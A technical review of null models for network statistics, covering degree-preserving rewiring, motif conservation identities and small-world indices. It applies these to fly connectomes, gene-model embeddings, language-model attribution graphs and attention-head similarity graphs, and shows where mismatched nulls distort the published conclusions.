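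A partly shuffled graph's result does not always fall between those of the original and a fully shuffled graph. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) report an earlier experiment on the fly's compass circuit, which keeps track of the direction the animal faces. Networks with 25% to 60% of their edges shuffled held a direction less accurately than networks shuffled as far as possible. In the same experiment, the real wiring beat 29 of 30 random graphs (p = 0.065) but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones (p = 0.23), so it had no clear advantage over graphs with the same degrees.

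### A whole connectome that kept its advantage

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the wiring of an adult male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million edges. They kept the wiring fixed and trained a separate weight for every edge, starting from random values. They made their degree-preserving graphs with five swaps per edge, which mixed them much more thoroughly than Dhiman's. Only 0.59% of the original edges were present afterwards, and nearly all of those had probably been recreated by chance.

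One task was to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. On unseen problems, the connectome averaged 92.8% over four training runs, and the rewired graphs averaged 67.9% over eight runs on three graphs. The connectome's worst run (78.8%) was better than the best rewired run (72.5%).

The other task was to describe two events sensed by the fly's legs, such as pressure on one leg followed by movement of another. The test reversed the order of the events and checked whether the network matched both versions to the right descriptions, which would happen one time in six by chance. The connectome scored 71.4%, which is 1.53 times the 46.6% average of 20 rewired graphs. The best rewired graph reached 58.9%. The connectome's z-score is about 3.5, and the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest that 20 null graphs allow.

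Cho and colleagues developed their settings with one placement of the word inputs and outputs, and used the same placement in the 20-graph comparison. With three other placements, the connectome still led four rewired graphs, but by a smaller margin of 12 to 16 percentage points. The size of its advantage therefore depends on where the task connects to the network.

### Features that the swaps removed or added

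Cho and colleagues measured several other properties of the graphs.

| Property | Connectome | Mean of 20 rewired graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Edges whose reverse also exists | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| Output neurons reachable from the inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Neurons in the largest group that can all reach one another | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Average shortest distance from word inputs to outputs | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Average shortest distance from sensory inputs to outputs | 2.55 | 1.38 |

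Disconnection between inputs and outputs does not explain why the rewired graphs did worse. But they had lost almost all their reciprocal edges, the pairs in which two neurons connect in both directions. Only about 0.09% of all possible edges exist in this connectome, so when a swap moves one edge of such a pair, the new edge rarely has a partner running the other way. The study tested whether wiring matters beyond degrees, and its 25-point difference could be due to reciprocal edges, communities of neurons, longer sensory pathways or some combination. Cho and colleagues suggest using nulls that preserve these features to separate their effects.

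Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, show how to preserve reciprocal edges by swapping one-way edges only with other one-way edges and handling two-way pairs separately. They simulated the leg circuits of a fly's nerve cord without training them, and scored how well opposing muscles alternated. The real wiring scored 0.31, and none of 40 rewired networks exceeded 0.15. Ten of those 40 kept the number of reciprocal pairs, so losing reciprocal edges can't explain the difference.

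Swaps can also add a feature, as the shorter sensory pathways in the table suggest. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, examined this in simulated flies that evolved to find food. In the connectome, 0.012% of the output from smell neurons went directly to the neurons that control movement. In degree-preserving graphs, the share was 10.6%, and after 600 generations those networks were fitter than the connectome. When Park preserved every edge leaving a sensory neuron or entering a motor neuron and swapped only the rest, the average difference in fitness almost vanished.

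Park then used swaps that preserved every degree to give the connectome itself direct connections from smell to movement. Fitness rose in all ten pairs of runs. Rewiring the same kinds of edges without creating shortcuts had almost no effect. Someone who used only the ordinary degree null would have concluded that the fly's wiring was worse than random, when in fact the null had gained a useful shortcut.

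A layered DAG has no reciprocal edges for randomization to remove, but randomization can add shortcuts between distant layers unless the null also fixes the edge density between each pair of layers.

### 141 hypotheses about gene models

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, applied several nulls to many claims about scGPT and Geneformer, transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. These models represent each gene as a vector, and Kendiukhov built graphs by linking genes with similar vectors. An AI system proposed 141 hypotheses about the geometry of these vectors, wrote the code and ran the tests.

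Four kinds of null appear in the study:

- A feature shuffle permutes each coordinate of the vectors across genes.
- A label permutation reassigns which pairs of genes count as regulating one another.
- Degree-preserving rewiring swaps edges in the neighbour graph.
- A matched null permutes the regulation labels only among gene pairs with similar degrees and a similar tendency to be active together.

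The strictest test required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null applied to it.

| Stage | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| Positive at least in direction | About 40 |
| Also passed the main null for that hypothesis | About 27 |
| Also passed the strictest test | Fewer than 15 |

The main null varied between hypotheses, so these totals don't show how many findings survived degree-preserving rewiring. Individual results show how much the choice of null could matter. Genes in scGPT appeared to form loops, and in lung tissue these loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers against the feature shuffle. Against degree-preserving rewiring, none of 24 tests was significant. Distance along the neighbour graph also identified regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against the matched null, the gain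 fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets.

The loop result doesn't show that degrees produce loops. The method counts a loop only if triangles don't fill it in, and neighbour graphs have many triangles because two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other. Rewiring breaks up most of those triangles, so the rewired graphs may have had many loops for a different reason than the original graphs did. If so, the null again changed something that nobody meant to test.

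### Does fixing degrees remove a real effect?

Degrees are part of a graph's topology. A fly's highly connected neurons evolved just as the rest of its wiring did, and an engineer who copied the connectome would copy its degrees too. If those degrees help the network learn, the connectome really is better than a random graph. A researcher who gives every control the connectome's degrees also gives the controls that advantage, and may wrongly conclude that topology doesn't matter.

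Fixing the degrees helps to locate the source of the effect but doesn't invalidate the comparison with the weaker null. The gap between the two nulls estimates how much the degrees contribute. Therianos gives an example using effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns of activity a network can sustain. It was 2,426 in the fly larva's connectome and 1,503 in a random network with the same numbers of neurons and edges. Rewired graphs that kept the degrees and the set of weights came within 1% of the connectome. The connectome's advantage over the random network is therefore real, but degrees and weights together account for nearly all of it.

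This reply is convincing as long as the study reports both comparisons and its conclusion matches what they show. Dhiman reports both, but concludes that "topology advantages" largely disappear, which is too broad if degrees count as topology. The results support the narrower claim that wiring beyond the degrees made no detectable difference in the first ten training steps. The objection is also weak here because the loss advantage had already disappeared against a random graph with different degrees, so the degree null had no effect left to remove.

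The reply's weaker point is its claim that the degree null can locate the source of a difference. A difference that survives the null could come from any feature that the swaps destroyed, as in Cho and colleagues' study, and one that disappears could be hidden by a feature the swaps added, as in Park's. Liu therefore recommends nulls that break one chosen feature at a time. Guan and colleagues did this while keeping the degrees fixed. When they exchanged inputs between the motor neurons for opposing leg muscles, the muscles stopped alternating. When they exchanged inputs only among neurons for the same muscle group, the network kept 81% to 96% of its original score. These results locate the effect far more precisely than rewiring the whole graph could.

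## Counting three-node patterns in language-model attribution graphs

We can calculate exactly how much a null graph allows counts of small patterns to vary, and sometimes they can vary almost not at all. A triad census is a common way to look for motifs, which are patterns that occur unusually often compared with null graphs. It records how edges join every set of three nodes. Of the 16 patterns possible in a directed graph, only six can occur in an acyclic one.

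| Pattern | Edges | Standard code |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 003 |
| Single edge | u→v | 012 |
| Chain | u→v, v→w | 021C |
| Out-star | u→v, u→w | 021D |
| In-star | u→w, v→w | 021U |
| Feedforward loop | u→v, v→w, u→w | 030T |

Of the other ten patterns, nine contain a mutual edge (edges in both directions between two nodes) and one is a directed cycle, u→v→w→u. Both routes in a feedforward loop lead from u to w, so it is not a cycle. The census assigns each set of three nodes to exactly one pattern, so the nodes of a feedforward loop don't also count as a chain.

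### A census of 99 attribution graphs

In early 2026, Michael J. Kenney released circuit-motifs, a program that counts three-node patterns in attribution graphs, the single-prompt graphs of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, featured the program in its newsletter (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

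Kenney analysed 99 graphs from the site, with 24 to 433 nodes and 82 to 31,265 edges. The prompts included arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety. The program made 1,000 rewired versions of each graph. Kenney describes the null as a configuration model that keeps every node's in-degree and out-degree and allows edges only from earlier layers to later ones.

| Pattern | Mean z-score | Direction |
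|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | +25.7 | Above the null in all graphs |
| Chain | +19.8 | Above the null in 97% |
| Five patterns with mutual edges | −15 to −17 | Below the null in 99–100% |

In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the strongest loop starts at the word "state", which drives one feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2. The layer 1 feature also drives the layer 2 feature. Kenney concluded that loops are much more common than degrees and forward flow can explain, and that all task types share a common structure.

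LessWrong, a discussion forum, rejected Kenney's post about these results with an automated message citing its rule against text that relies heavily on a language model. The rejection concerns how Kenney wrote the post and is not evidence for or against the numbers. However, simple counting is enough to show a problem with the numbers.

### What the degrees already determine

Take any two-edge path u→v→w in an acyclic graph without repeated edges. If no edge joins u and w, the three nodes form a chain. If u→w exists, they form a feedforward loop. The edge w→u can't exist, because it would close a cycle. Node v is in the middle of in_v × out_v such paths, and each loop contains exactly one of them, so

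chains + loops = Σ in_v × out_v.

Two edges that leave the same node belong to an out-star or to a loop, and so do two edges that arrive at the same node, with in-stars in place of out-stars. Each loop contains one pair of each kind, which gives

out-stars + loops = Σ out_v (out_v − 1) / 2,

in-stars + loops = Σ in_v (in_v − 1) / 2.

If the null keeps every degree, the right-hand sides are the same in every null graph, so the number of loops determines the whole census. Each additional loop means one fewer chain, one fewer out-star and one fewer in-star. Because the numbers of nodes and edges don't change, it also means three more node triples with a single edge and one fewer with no edges.

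The number of chains is a constant minus the number of loops, so both counts have the same standard deviation in the null graphs, and the observed number of chains is as far below its mean as the observed number of loops is above its mean. The z-score for chains is therefore the negative of the z-score for loops. Out-stars, in-stars and empty sets have the same z-score as chains, while single edges have the same z-score as loops. The ten patterns with mutual edges or cycles never occur in the observed graph or any null graph, so their z-scores are undefined.

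Wegner (2014) published six such identities for general directed graphs in *Motif Conservation Laws for the Configuration Model*, using a null that also keeps each node's number of mutual edges. In an acyclic graph, three of the six reduce to the identities above and the other three become 0 = 0. Wegner also used the identities to explain why triangles and open three-node patterns tend to have z-scores of opposite sign.

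A null that keeps degrees uses a lot of information from the observed graph. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) counts 2N + 1 parameters for a directed configuration model with N nodes, and 2 for a null that keeps only the numbers of nodes and edges. The configuration model for Kenney's largest graph therefore has 867 parameters.

### A five-node check

A small graph shows how layer order affects the census. Node p is in layer 1, q in layer 2, r in layer 3, and s and t in layer 4. The edges are p→q, p→s, q→r, q→t, r→s and r→t. The only feedforward loop consists of q, r and t.

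If the null keeps layer order and all degrees, p must connect to q, because q has no other possible source. p's second edge can go to r, s or t, and this choice determines all the other edges. This gives three possible graphs, one with no loops and two with one loop each.

If the null preserves the degrees but not the layers, four more graphs are possible. All four contain the backward edge r→q, and two also contain q→r, which makes a mutual edge.

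| Pattern | Observed | Mean, layer order kept | z | Mean, layers ignored | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | 1 | 0.67 | +0.71 | 0.57 | +0.87 |
| Chain | 3 | 3.33 | −0.71 | 2.29 | +0.48 |
| Out-star | 2 | 2.33 | −0.71 | 1.86 | +0.22 |
| In-star | 1 | 1.33 | −0.71 | 1.43 | −0.87 |
| Any pattern with a mutual edge | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.86 | −0.63 |

Every defined z-score has the same magnitude when the null graphs keep layer order. When they don't, loops and chains are both more common than in the null graphs. The identities do not hold for the two graphs with a mutual edge, because that edge uses up degrees that would otherwise form chains or loops.

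### Which null fits the published scores

Kenney's scores conflict with the null that Kenney describes. If the mean for loops is +25.7, the mean for chains should be −25.7, but Kenney reports +19.8. The conflict appears in nearly every graph, since loops were above the null in all 99 and chains in about 96. For the graph of one prompt that the model refused to answer, Kenney reports +19.0 for loops and +7.9 for chains, but by the identity the score for chains should be −19.0.

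The mutual-edge patterns have a z-score of −15, which means that they were common in the null graphs, so the null graphs must have had edges running backward. Kenney also reports that z-scores differed significantly between types of task for 11 of the 16 patterns, although only six patterns have a defined z-score under the null as described.

The published scores therefore cannot all come from that null. This conclusion is derived here from the identities and Kenney's own description, not taken from a published review. The program's code is on GitHub, so others can check which null it used.

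Two innocent explanations don't resolve the conflict. Kenney's definition of 021C confuses the chain with the out-star, but the z-score for out-stars would also have to be −25.7. The program might also have created repeated edges and then merged them. Merging would lower some degrees and could leave both chains and loops above the null, but it can't create mutual edges.

The signs do fit a null that keeps the degrees and ignores the layers, as in the last column of the table. Attribution graphs are dense enough that ignoring the layers has a large effect. The graph for the refused prompt has 69 nodes and 876 edges, so 37% of all pairs of nodes have an edge. If we placed 876 edges at random without regard to layers, about 82 pairs would have edges in both directions, which is impossible in the real graph.

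If the null did ignore layers, some of the excess of feedforward loops arises simply because all edges point forward. Of the eight ways to direct the three edges of a triangle, six give a feedforward loop and two give a cycle. In an acyclic graph every triangle is a feedforward loop, so it has a third more of these loops than a graph with the same triangles and random edge directions would have on average. Attribution graphs may still have more feedforward loops than their layers and degrees imply, but we can't determine this from Kenney's scores.

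To find out, researchers could repeat the test with swaps inside each pair of layers and report only the number of loops, since the rest of the census adds no information. The null graphs should also preserve the order of the prompt. Each feature belongs to a position in the text, and these language models cannot pass information from later positions to earlier ones, so a swap that ignores position can create edges that are impossible in the model.

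### Why the profiles looked alike

Raw z-scores in Kenney's data rose with the number of edges (rank correlation 0.86). To compare graphs of different sizes, Kenney scaled each graph's vector of z-scores to length 1. The average profiles for the different types of task had cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.998, where 1 means identical. Kenney took this as evidence of a universal structural backbone.

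These similarities would carry no information under the null that Kenney describes, because the six defined z-scores have the same absolute value and each becomes +0.41 or −0.41 after scaling. Every graph with more loops than its null mean therefore has the same profile, whatever the prompt. Under a null that ignores layers, the profiles can differ, but they all share large deficits in patterns that no attribution graph can contain.

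This also affects the proposal in *A Path Already Walked* to test whether motif z-scores group fine-tuned models by behaviour. If the null keeps degrees and layer order, as the proposal requires, the three-node z-scores of an acyclic graph amount to a single number, and scaling leaves only that number's sign. The test needs larger patterns, a weaker null or more information about each edge.

Edges in attribution graphs can have positive or negative weights. Recording the signs distinguishes eight kinds of feedforward loop, so the census can have up to eight free numbers instead of one, even if the null keeps each node's positive and negative degrees separately. In the Dallas graph, Kenney found a loop in which a feature for "a capital" supports its own continuation through an indirect route and suppresses it through the direct one. A signed census could test whether such loops are unusually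 common.

### Removing cycles after randomising

Some studies rewire a network without regard to order and then delete edges until no cycles remain. Price, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *People, Places & Things*, did this with networks of researchers, institutions, papers and patents from 23 programmes of ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy research. One of their eight patterns is the citation cluster, three documents with a citation between each pair, which is always a feedforward loop when the citations contain no cycles.

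For each programme, they made 100 rewired networks that kept every node's degrees for each type of edge. They then deleted every citation in a directed cycle from both the real and the rewired networks. Most patterns stayed near their null values. The main exception was citation clusters, which had a z-score above 2 in 11 of the 23 programmes.

Price and colleagues warn that this procedure may inflate the z-scores. The real citations mostly follow publication dates, so they contain few cycles. After rewiring, a 2012 paper can cite a 2018 paper, so the rewired networks contain more cycles and lose more edges when the program removes those cycles. With fewer edges, they have fewer clusters, so the real network looks more clustered by comparison. Price and colleagues don't know how large the effect is. They recommend allowing a swap only if both newly cited documents are older than the documents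 that cite them.

Ignoring layers and then deleting cycles can also hide a faulty null without correcting its z-scores. In the five-node example, the deletion removes both q→r and r→q from the two null graphs with a mutual edge, and with them the visible sign that the null allowed impossible edges. Those two graphs had no loops or chains before the deletion and have none afterwards, so the z-scores stay at +0.87 for loops and +0.48 for chains. A null that respects layer order throughout gives +0.71 and −0.71.

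### Networks without skip edges

A network without skip edges has no triangles, and therefore no feedforward loops. The number of loops was the only count in the three-node census that the degrees didn't determine, so every null graph has the same census as the original network, and every three-node z-score is undefined. The smallest patterns whose counts can differ from the null have four nodes.

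Suppose four nodes in one layer each send two edges to the next layer, where four nodes each receive two. The edges form either two separate squares, each with two nodes that send edges to the same two targets, or a single ring through all eight nodes. Of the 90 possible graphs, 18 have two squares and 72 have none, for a mean of 0.4. The degrees therefore don't determine the number of squares.

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for four-node and six-node motifs in a network of this kind, with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units. They trained it on two artificial classification tasks, one with hierarchical data and one with independent clusters, and tried three ways of drawing the starting weights. They then sorted the weights into strongly positive, strongly negative, mild and near zero, treated the near-zero weights as absent,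 and counted patterns with the program FANMOD.

Two four-node patterns stood out under every starting scheme. One was the diamond, in which one node reaches another through either of two intermediate nodes. Zambra and colleagues noted that the same patterns are common in cell signalling networks, and suggested that both kinds of network process information similarly.

How much this means depends on the null graphs. Zambra and colleagues describe their random networks only as replicas based on the local properties of the original, probably each node's degrees. If the replicas could break the layer order, diamonds would look significant in almost any layered network.

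We can see this in a network with three layers of two units and every possible edge between neighbouring layers. It contains four diamonds. No other graph has the same degrees and layer order, so the diamond count gives no information about training. But if the null ignores layers, 25 graphs have the same degrees, and the other 24 contain no diamonds because they all have an edge between the two middle units. The z-score for diamonds is then +4.9. If the null also excludes mutual edges, nine graphs remain, and the z-score is still +2.8.

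Diamonds were already among the most significant patterns in the study's untrained networks, especially with two of the three initialization schemes. A network with independent random weights is close to a random draw from a null that swaps edges within each pair of layers, so its z-scores under that null should mostly be near zero. The strong motifs before training therefore also suggest that the study's null did not match the architecture.

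Zambra and colleagues also compared the scores before and after training, which should cancel part of this bias. But training changes the size of the weights and therefore how many count as edges, which affects the z-scores. They acknowledge that some of their motifs may reflect the layered design, and that they often chose thresholds and other settings by judgement.

### Conservation checks for two-layer patterns

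*Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* applies the same kind of counting to two-layer networks. Its main example has 637 edges linking 17 tourists to the 80 sites they rated. Among the three-node patterns, 84.7% join one tourist to two sites, and the rest join two tourists to one site. This split does not necessarily reflect how tourists behave.

The degrees fix both counts exactly, and the average degrees alone nearly reproduce the split. Tourists average about 37.5 edges and sites about 8. If every tourist and every site had its group's average, tourists would account for 84.0% of the pairs. There are fewer tourists than sites, so each tourist has more edges on average and forms many more pairs.

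With four nodes, two patterns remain free. One is the square, and the other is the open path, which joins two tourists and two sites with three edges. To count three-edge paths, take each edge as the middle one and extend it at both ends. Each square contains four such paths that are not open, so

open paths = Σ (d_tourist − 1)(d_site − 1) − 4 × squares,

where the sum runs over all edges and d is the degree of the node at each end. Unlike the sums for three-node patterns, this one can change when the degrees stay the same, because it depends on which tourists connect to which sites.

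The tourist network had about as many squares as the null graphs (z = 1.0) but fewer open paths (z = −5.8). The difference of 2,243 paths, or 2.4% of the null mean, was small but very unlikely under the null. Leaving out any one tourist still gave z-scores between −4.5 and −8.1.

The missing paths are well established for this network, but their cause is less certain. The formula attributes 64.4% of the deficit to the sum over edges and 35.6% to the squares. When the study left out one tourist at a time, the first share ranged from 36.6% to 116.5%. The two parts are also strongly correlated across the null graphs (0.968), so the data can't separate them reliably.

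Conservation rules can also expose mistakes in data. The audit examined published pattern counts for 36 monthly networks of customers and luxury goods. The counts for item-centred patterns require at least 89,502 edges, but the source reports only 26,451 transactions for the same networks, so the two figures are incompatible.

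## Small-world and hub claims about attention heads

Some graphs of attention heads are undirected, so a null graph can't add backward edges. A null graph that ignores layers can still mislead, because heads in the same or neighbouring layers tend to be similar. This matters for *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports that language models with a higher small-world index reason better.

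### From head activity to an index

Huang and colleagues recorded each head's query, the vector that it uses to select which positions in the text to draw on. They averaged the queries over the model's answer, which gives each head one vector per question. For each pair of heads, they then looked for combinations of the two heads' query coordinates that rise and fall together across questions. The strengths of these matches, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, are called canonical correlations and lie between 0 and 1. The similarity of two heads is

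S = atanh(ρ₁) + atanh(ρ₂) + …,

where atanh gives extra weight to correlations near 1. The most similar 25% of all pairs become edges. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs, so its graph has 130,944 edges. They have no direction, and many can join heads in the same layer.

The index is a variant of σ:

SWI = (C / C_null) × (E / E_null).

E is global efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of heads, so short paths raise it. Linked pairs contribute 1 and all others at most 1/2, so at 25% density E can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A random graph of this size almost reaches that limit unless many heads have few or no edges. Short paths therefore add almost nothing to the index, and a value well above 1 mainly reflects clustering.

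### The association with reasoning loss

The questions came from DRE-Bench, a set of abstract puzzles with hidden rules. Huang and colleagues used 200 puzzles from each of the two easiest levels. They measured performance by the loss per token of the correct answer, where lower is better. The table below lists the means over three seeds from their appendix and adds each model's number of layers.

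| Model | Layers | Loss, level 1 | Index, level 1 | Loss, level 2 | Index, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

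They also tested seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Between steps 4,000 and 143,000, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on level 1 and from 0.46 to 1.19 on level 2, while the loss fell.

In all four comparisons, the order by index matches the order by loss. For six unrelated models, this would happen by chance one time in 720. The checkpoints are weaker evidence, because anything that changes steadily during training will line up with the loss. The six models aren't independent, since larger models tend to be deeper and better at reasoning. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of layers and heads, and the better model still has the higher index.

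The appendix also lists standard deviations, from 0.07 to 0.49 for the six models and up to 0.88 for Pythia. If these are in the same units as the index, the ranges for even the first and last Pythia checkpoints overlap.

Twelve of the 14 Pythia values are below 1, as are both values for Llama-3.2-1B. These graphs are not small-world by the usual criterion, although the study presents small-world organization as a general property of language models. The association uses the index as a continuous measure, so it doesn't depend on that criterion.

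Fixing the density can itself create a trend. *Large-scale network integration in the human brain tracks temporal fluctuations* describes how, in brain imaging, a fixed density includes more unreliable edges when similarities are weaker overall. If early checkpoints have weaker similarities, their graphs may be noisier. But noise pushes the index towards 1, so it can't explain why the index starts at 0.46.

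### A null without layers

Huang and colleagues made their null graphs with ordinary edge swaps, which keep each head's degree. Nothing in the method description or appendix restricts the swaps by layer, so the null graphs are generated without regard to layer.

Edges within a layer are legitimate here, because two heads in the same layer can behave alike without either feeding the other. The null graph should therefore keep the density within each layer and between each pair of layers, rather than enforce forward order.

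A simple model shows the effect of leaving this out. It has 10 layers of 20 heads, and two heads are linked with probability 0.5 if they share a layer and 0.05 if they don't. The graph has no other structure. Each head has 19 possible neighbours in its own layer and 180 elsewhere, so its expected degree is 19 × 0.5 + 180 × 0.05 = 18.5. Dividing by the 199 other heads gives a density of 0.093.

To find the clustering, consider one head and all the pairs of neighbours that it could have.

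| Location of the two neighbours | Expected pairs | Chance that they are linked | Expected linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the head's layer | 171 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 42.75 | 0.5 | 21.38 |
| One in the head's layer, one elsewhere | 3,420 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 85.50 | 0.05 | 4.28 |
| Both in the same other layer | 1,710 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 4.28 | 0.5 | 2.14 |
| In two different other layers | 14,400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 36.00 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
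| Total | 168.53 | | 29.59 |

The expected clustering is 29.59 / 168.53 = 0.176. Averaging the clustering of individual heads, as the study does, gives about 0.18. The heads all have similar degrees, so swapping edges without regard to layers lowers clustering to about the overall density, 0.09. The ratio of the graph's clustering to the null's is 0.176 / 0.093 = 1.89. Efficiency is about 2% below its null value, so the small-world index is also about 1.9. A null that keeps the density of every layer and layer pair has the same expected clustering as the graph, so the ratio against that null is about 1.

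The model is much sparser than the study's graphs, and density affects clustering. In a graph of 32 layers with 32 heads each and 25% density, only 3% of all pairs of heads share a layer. Even if all those pairs had edges and the other edges were random, clustering would be 2.5% above the overall density. Similarity within layers therefore can't explain an index of 1.8 by itself.

Similarity between nearby layers could raise the layer-blind index above 1. If heads up to four layers apart are linked with probability 0.6 and more distant heads with probability 0.13, which keeps the density at 25%, the index is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.06, it is about 1.9. Most of the study's values above 1 fall within this range, although the only structure in these graphs is a preference for nearby layers.

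Huang and colleagues don't report edge counts by layer, so we don't know how strong that preference is in the study's graphs. Some preference is likely, because heads in the same layer share an input, and Li and colleagues found that a shared input greatly inflates the correlations between heads. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that nearby layers are more similar than distant ones in a model that writes by filling in masked words. That comparison used whole layers in a different kind of model, so it is only indirect evidence about queries.

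### The same problem in brain recordings

Neuroscientists have met the same problem with physical distance instead of layer distance. In *From brain to earth and climate systems*, Bialonski, Horstmann and Lehnertz (2010) recorded magnetic activity from a person's brain with 130 sensors and linked the most strongly correlated pairs, with 15 links per sensor on average. Clustering was 4.21 times as high as in null graphs with the same degrees, and paths were 1.53 times as long. When they ignored the recordings and linked the closest sensors instead, the ratios were 4.97 and 1.55, so the positions of the sensors were enough to make the network look small-world.

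Correlations also create triangles, because if one signal has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* notes that even networks built from independent processes can look small-world for this reason. Edge swaps destroy these triangles, so the null graphs have too few of them.

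Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, measured how much the choice of null affects small-world results. Huang and colleagues cite this paper for their edge-swap null, but Hosseini and Kesler warn against using such nulls for correlation networks. They correlated the volumes of 90 brain regions across 31 healthy young people and across 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia. Edge swaps gave higher normalised clustering than either of two nulls based on random correlations. With the one that matched the distribution of the observed correlations, the small-world index was below 1.2. The difference in clustering between the groups had a p-value of 0.046 with edge swaps, and 0.151 and 0.371 with the other two nulls. The choice of null can therefore change both the size of the index and which of two networks looks more clustered relative to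 chance. The claim about reasoning depends on that kind of comparison between networks.

Deng and Jin avoid mixing layers in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* by studying each layer separately. They report small-world structure and hubs among 16,384 features per layer in two small Gemma 3 models. Their edges depend on which features are active together, so extra triangles from correlation could still affect the result.

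### Hubs that share a layer

In a directed graph of heads, ignoring layers can cause the opposite error and hide a rich club. As in the eight-node example, a null graph that ignores layers can link hubs in the same layer, but the real network can't.

In the network of three two-unit layers from the discussion of diamonds, the two middle units are the hubs, with four edges each compared with two for every other unit. No edge joins them, because they share a layer. The 25 graphs with the same degrees average 1.6 edges between the hubs, out of a possible two, so the normalised rich-club coefficient is 0 / 0.8 = 0. Researchers usually take a value below 1 to mean that hubs are linked less than in a random graph, as *Identifying rich clubs in spatiotemporal interaction networks* (2025) explains. Here it is below 1 only because both hubs are in the middle layer. A null that respects the layers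 has no edges between the hubs either, so the coefficient relative to that null is undefined.

The error is smaller when only some pairs of hubs share a layer. Suppose a network has 12 hubs, six in each of two layers. Of their 66 pairs, 30 share a layer and can't be linked. If the other 36 are linked exactly as often as hubs are in the layer-blind null, the normalised coefficient is 36 / 66 = 0.55. The error is minor when hubs are spread evenly over many layers. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, only 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads share a layer.

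Position also affects which heads become hubs. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. A head scored highly as a hub if it was the strongest match for many earlier heads or many later ones. In GPT-2 small, head L4H7, in layer 4, had the highest score for incoming matches to its value weights, which determine what information a head passes on.

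These scores don't correct for the layer, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge. If each head's strongest later match were random, a head in the last layer would receive 3.0 matches on average, compared with 0.43 in layer 4 and 0.09 in layer 1, with layers numbered from 0. Late heads therefore have a large advantage, but L4H7 came first without it. This result would be more surprising under a null that respects layer order. L4H7's attention pattern is separate evidence that the head is unusual, because each position in the text attends mostly to itself.

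### What the pruning result supports

Huang and colleagues also used their graphs to decide which weights to remove from a model. They divided the heads into communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's edge weight that stays inside its community, and the bridge score is higher when the weight is spread evenly over several communities. They measured a head's importance by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the size of the head's output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Core scores above the median were also more common among important heads, at 49.4% compared with 23.8%. These two figures imply that only 30% of all heads have core scores above the median, so at least a fifth must be tied at the median, which the study doesn't explain.

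The pruning method, Small-World Allocation, removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores. It also averages these scores over each layer to decide how much to remove from the whole layer, including the parts that aren't attention heads. The table shows Qwen3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, after two standard pruning programs removed 70% of its weights.

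| How the pruning is distributed | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 71.10 | 30.05 |
| FARMS (based on each layer's weight matrices) | 65.46 | 25.13 |
| ATP (rises steadily with depth) | 57.31 | 28.93 |
| Layer scores only | 58.29 | 30.31 |
| Head scores only | 97.55 | 40.07 |
| Layer and head scores | 52.56 | 20.10 |

Small-World Allocation had the lowest perplexity for all six models, with both programs and at both levels of pruning. Neither score involves a null graph, so a faulty null can't explain this. The result is good evidence that the graphs contain useful information about where to prune a model.

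The evidence that this information concerns individual heads is weaker. With both programs, head scores alone did worse than uniform pruning. With Wanda, layer scores alone did about as well as ATP, which doesn't use a graph. With Wanda at 70%, Small-World Allocation improved on ATP by 8% for Qwen3-8B and by 2% to 5% for four other models.

The scores may reflect depth. The community-detection program ignores layers and finds groups with more edges than their degrees predict, so if nearby layers are similar, the communities could largely be runs of neighbouring layers. Researchers could test this by shuffling the combined scores among the heads within each layer before pruning, which preserves each layer's average score and therefore the amount removed from it. If perplexity stays the same, the positions of individual heads don't matter.

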